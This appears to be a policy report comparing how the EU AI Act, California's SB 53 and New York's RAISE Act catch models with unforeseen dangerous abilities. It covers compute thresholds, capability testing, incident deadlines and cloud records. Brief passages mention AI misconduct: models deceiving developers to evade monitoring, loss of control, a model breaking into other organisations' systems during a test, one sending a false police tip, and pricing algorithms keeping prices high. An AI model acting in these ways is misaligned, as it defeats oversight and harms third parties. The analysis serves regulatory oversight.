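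Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. They can usually tell before training ends because they have to reserve computing power in advance, according to a passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model from earlier, at about $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, is therefore above the European threshold and just below the Californian one.

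A compute threshold does not depend on what the developer intended or thought to test. Its main weakness is that developers keep learning to get more ability from the same computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Suppose a model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. This is what an equally good model would need two years later:

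| Halving time | Reduction over two years | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 28-fold | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 8 months | 8-fold | $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ |

The new model is below the EU's threshold in every row, though it predicts text as well as a model that was three times over the threshold. The estimate is based on models up to 2023 and may not hold for later ones, or for a particular skill such as hacking.

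DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model from which R1 was trained, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining therefore took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a third of the EU threshold, and R1's further training added comparatively little. Yet R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models available, on several tests of mathematics and coding. Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses when answering, which has become an important source of ability.

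A fixed threshold also covers more unremarkable models over time. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass $10^{25}$ within a few years. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so by April 2026. Raising the threshold would exempt companies with unremarkable models, but it would also exempt more models like DeepSeek's.

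### Specialised models and unexpected firms

Some models fall outside both laws, however much computation they use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's guidance that a model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose. SB 53 covers only models that are trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output".

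That last condition makes the developer's declared purpose matter again. If an advertising company's enormous model became general by accident, the company could argue that it had never designed the model for generality. The EU's definition would fit this case better because it depends on what a model can do, but someone would still have to notice that the model had become general.

A narrow model can also be dangerous. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations but a threshold of only $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Lower thresholds for risky data make sense, but they require lawmakers to know in advance which data is risky. No compute threshold would catch the tiny pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high in simulations. A competition authority that monitors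 prices is more likely to detect such algorithms.

The EU has separate rules for AI in some specialised products, such as medical devices, and these start later. Companies have until 2 August 2028 to comply, according to the National Law Review.

A capable model may also come from a company that nobody was watching. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade, had bought thousands of advanced chips before it set up DeepSeek in 2023. There was no reason to include a hedge fund in a list of AGI projects compiled in 2020. After 2023, a test based on declared purpose would have identified DeepSeek better than the EU's compute threshold, since DeepSeek openly said it wanted to build AGI.

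Most companies that sell AI products adapt someone else's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computation it has itself used or intends to use, so a retailer that fine-tunes a very large model for customer service does not seem to count. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. These rules exempt ordinary firms, and the original developer usually knows far more about the model anyway. But if fine-tuning brings out a new ability, the retailer may be the only one able to notice it.

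### Measured capability

The most direct way to regulate models is by what they can do. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if suitable tests show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

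In principle, this could cover an efficient model trained with far fewer than $10^{25}$ operations. But someone has to test the model first, and the threshold was meant to identify which developers' models need testing. A developer that has never tested its model for hacking ability has no result to report, and the Commission has little reason to ask for one.

The official criteria only partly avoid this circle. The list on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* page starts with the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, and the training compute, all of which the Commission can consider without testing the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users and access to tools. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that the Commission gave low priority that year to further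 rules on these criteria.

The three methods would treat some hypothetical developers very differently:

| Developer | Declared purpose | EU compute threshold | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory that says it is building AGI and uses $10^{26}$ operations | Found | Found | Found |
| A company that builds a general assistant with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and never mentions AGI | Missed | Found | Found, if someone tests it |
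| A start-up whose efficient model matches that assistant with $4 \times 10^{24}$ | Missed, unless it mentions AGI | Missed | Found, if someone tests it |
| A shop whose pricing algorithm learns to keep prices high | Missed | Missed | Found only if someone tests it alongside its rivals' algorithms |

Regulators can combine the strengths of the last two methods by using computation to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. The EU treats models above its computation threshold roughly this way. Its power to designate smaller models could cover some of those the threshold misses, but only if outsiders test them and tell the Commission what they find.

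### What the EU requires

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information or access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

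activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page lists the main duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice gives a more detailed way to comply. It is voluntary, but most of the relevant companies have signed it.

Signatories must always assess four risks, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists, along with threats to fundamental rights:

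- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also consider what other risks their model might pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The range of such risks is very wide. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts the risks discussed in 86 academic works into 13 categories, including discrimination and harm to animals.

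The code's testing rules come closest to requiring a search for unintended abilities. Companies must include open-ended tests meant to reveal "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but they run these tests to understand a risk they have already identified. A company that never thought of a risk could follow the procedure and still not look for the ability behind it.

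Signatories also have to run lighter tests during development at points they set in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or more people get access to the model. These tests matter for internal use, which the Act generally exempts if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A full assessment is due before the model goes on the market, and the AI Office normally gets the report on it by then. Employees could therefore use a capable model for months before the AI Office sees its full test results.

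The report must describe the model's capabilities, how the company trained it and on what data, and how future versions may differ over the next six months. The company must also estimate when one of its models will reach the next level of risk. The public gets at most a summary of these records, but the full versions could help the AI Office work out whether an ability was untargeted or unforeseen. However, a "high-level" description of the training may be too vague to settle a dispute like the one over Mythos Preview.

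If a model's capabilities change materially, the company must update its report within a reasonable time. For incidents, the deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
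| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also requires companies to give enough independent evaluators free access to look for such abilities in their most capable models on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A model is exempt if it is no riskier than one already judged safe. Companies normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

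### What California and New York require

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets two levels of requirements. Anyone who trains a general model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish a short report when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents. Those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how they assess dangerous capabilities, involve outside evaluators, and manage risks from internal use.

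California's law is clearer than the EU's about models in internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, even if they never sell the model. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 does little to address abilities that nobody expected. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition does not obviously cover an attack in which a criminal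 closely supervises a model that is very good at hacking. Developers must list a model's intended uses in their published report, but SB 53 does not require them to search for unintended abilities unrelated to catastrophic risks.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include physical harm from a stolen or uncontrolled model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

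When New York's RAISE Act was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, described it as similar to California's SB 53. Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act will take effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

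Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that California acted when there was no federal legislation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it makes the future of both laws less certain.

### Known cases under these rules

The EU and California both base their reporting deadlines mainly on harm. A new ability that has not yet hurt anyone is usually not an incident, so officials would learn of it from a company's assessments, if at all. This is how the rules would probably treat some of the cases described earlier, if they applied to the model and the place in question:

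| Case | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discover that an unreleased model is very good at hacking | The company describes it in the report due by release | It appears in a quarterly summary if the company assessed it as a catastrophic risk from internal use |
| A model in a security test breaks into other organisations' systems | Report within five days, if the breach is serious | Probably no incident report, as nobody was hurt |
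| A model sends a false tip to the police | Probably no incident report | Probably no incident report |
| Researchers find a weakness in widely used cryptography with an unreleased model | No incident report until it causes serious harm | No incident report until it causes catastrophic harm |

The case in the last row is the most worrying, because officials need to know about such a weakness before anyone uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the US government promptly. A duty to report a newly discovered dangerous ability within days, whether or not it has caused harm, would suit such cases better than a duty to report incidents.

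Employees can fill some of the gaps in the reports. SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for reporting possible violations. Neither is designed for an employee who has only noticed that a model can do something surprising.

### What cloud providers could see

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could notice a large training run before anyone outside the developer does. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations per second, and the customer achieves 40% of that speed. The total is

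$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{25}$$

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it could work out that the customer may have reached the EU's threshold without reading any of the customer's data. This would be especially useful for finding firms that nobody thinks of as AI developers.

A cloud provider could not tell from the bill whether a customer had trained one large model, trained 50 small ones, or run an existing model for its users. A customer could also split the work between two providers, so that each saw only part of it. Officials can use cloud records to decide whom to question, but they would still need tests to find out what a model can do.

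Rules that rely on cloud providers leave out developers that own their chips, as High-Flyer did. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both cloud providers and AI developers, so requiring them to examine their customers' work would give them information about competitors. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. A similar rule for all customers would be more useful for finding unintended abilities, since domestic companies' models are no less likely to have them.

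### The burden on ordinary firms

Both laws leave out nearly every company that trains a narrow model or adapts someone else's, so the usual objection to wider rules, that they would overload ordinary firms with paperwork, has limited force so far. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold because of this objection. The EU's code also simplifies some duties for small companies. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models might later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

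The objection is stronger against a rule that would make everyone test. The tests themselves could be cheap. At the ten cents or so that each of GPT-4o's self-invented tasks cost, 1,000 of them would cost about $100. The trouble is what happens to the results. Imagine that 10,000 firms test one model each, that ten of the models really have a dangerous ability, and that the test detects 80% of these but also raises a false alarm for 2% of harmless models:

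| | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | 10 | 8 |
| No dangerous ability | 9,990 | About 200 |

Only about one in 26 alarms would be real. Investigators would have to examine every alarm, and the test would still miss two dangerous models. A second, more careful test could rule out most of the false alarms, but someone would have to pay experts to run it. It would be more sensible to require testing first from firms whose models are unusually large, learn from risky data, or can act on the internet without supervision. Other firms could have the much lighter duty of reporting any dangerous ability they happen to find.

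### Surveillance

Looking for unintended abilities can also involve monitoring people. Developers search users' conversations for signs of trouble, and the EU's code lists logging inputs and outputs and monitoring social media among its suggested methods. A government that could demand all these records would learn a lot about people who had done nothing wrong.

Regulators can do much of the work without such records. They can measure computation without knowing what a model is for, and they can test a model without seeing its customers' conversations. The code also recommends that developers protect privacy when they log how people use a model. If regulators need transcripts, they can ask for samples from tests. The code, for example, requires at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation.

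Companies also worry about revealing their own secrets. California exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from its public records law, and lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the removal. These protections make candid reports more likely, but they may also keep outsiders from ever learning that a company has reported a dangerous ability. The state could publish how many such reports it receives, and what kinds of ability they concern, without naming anyone.
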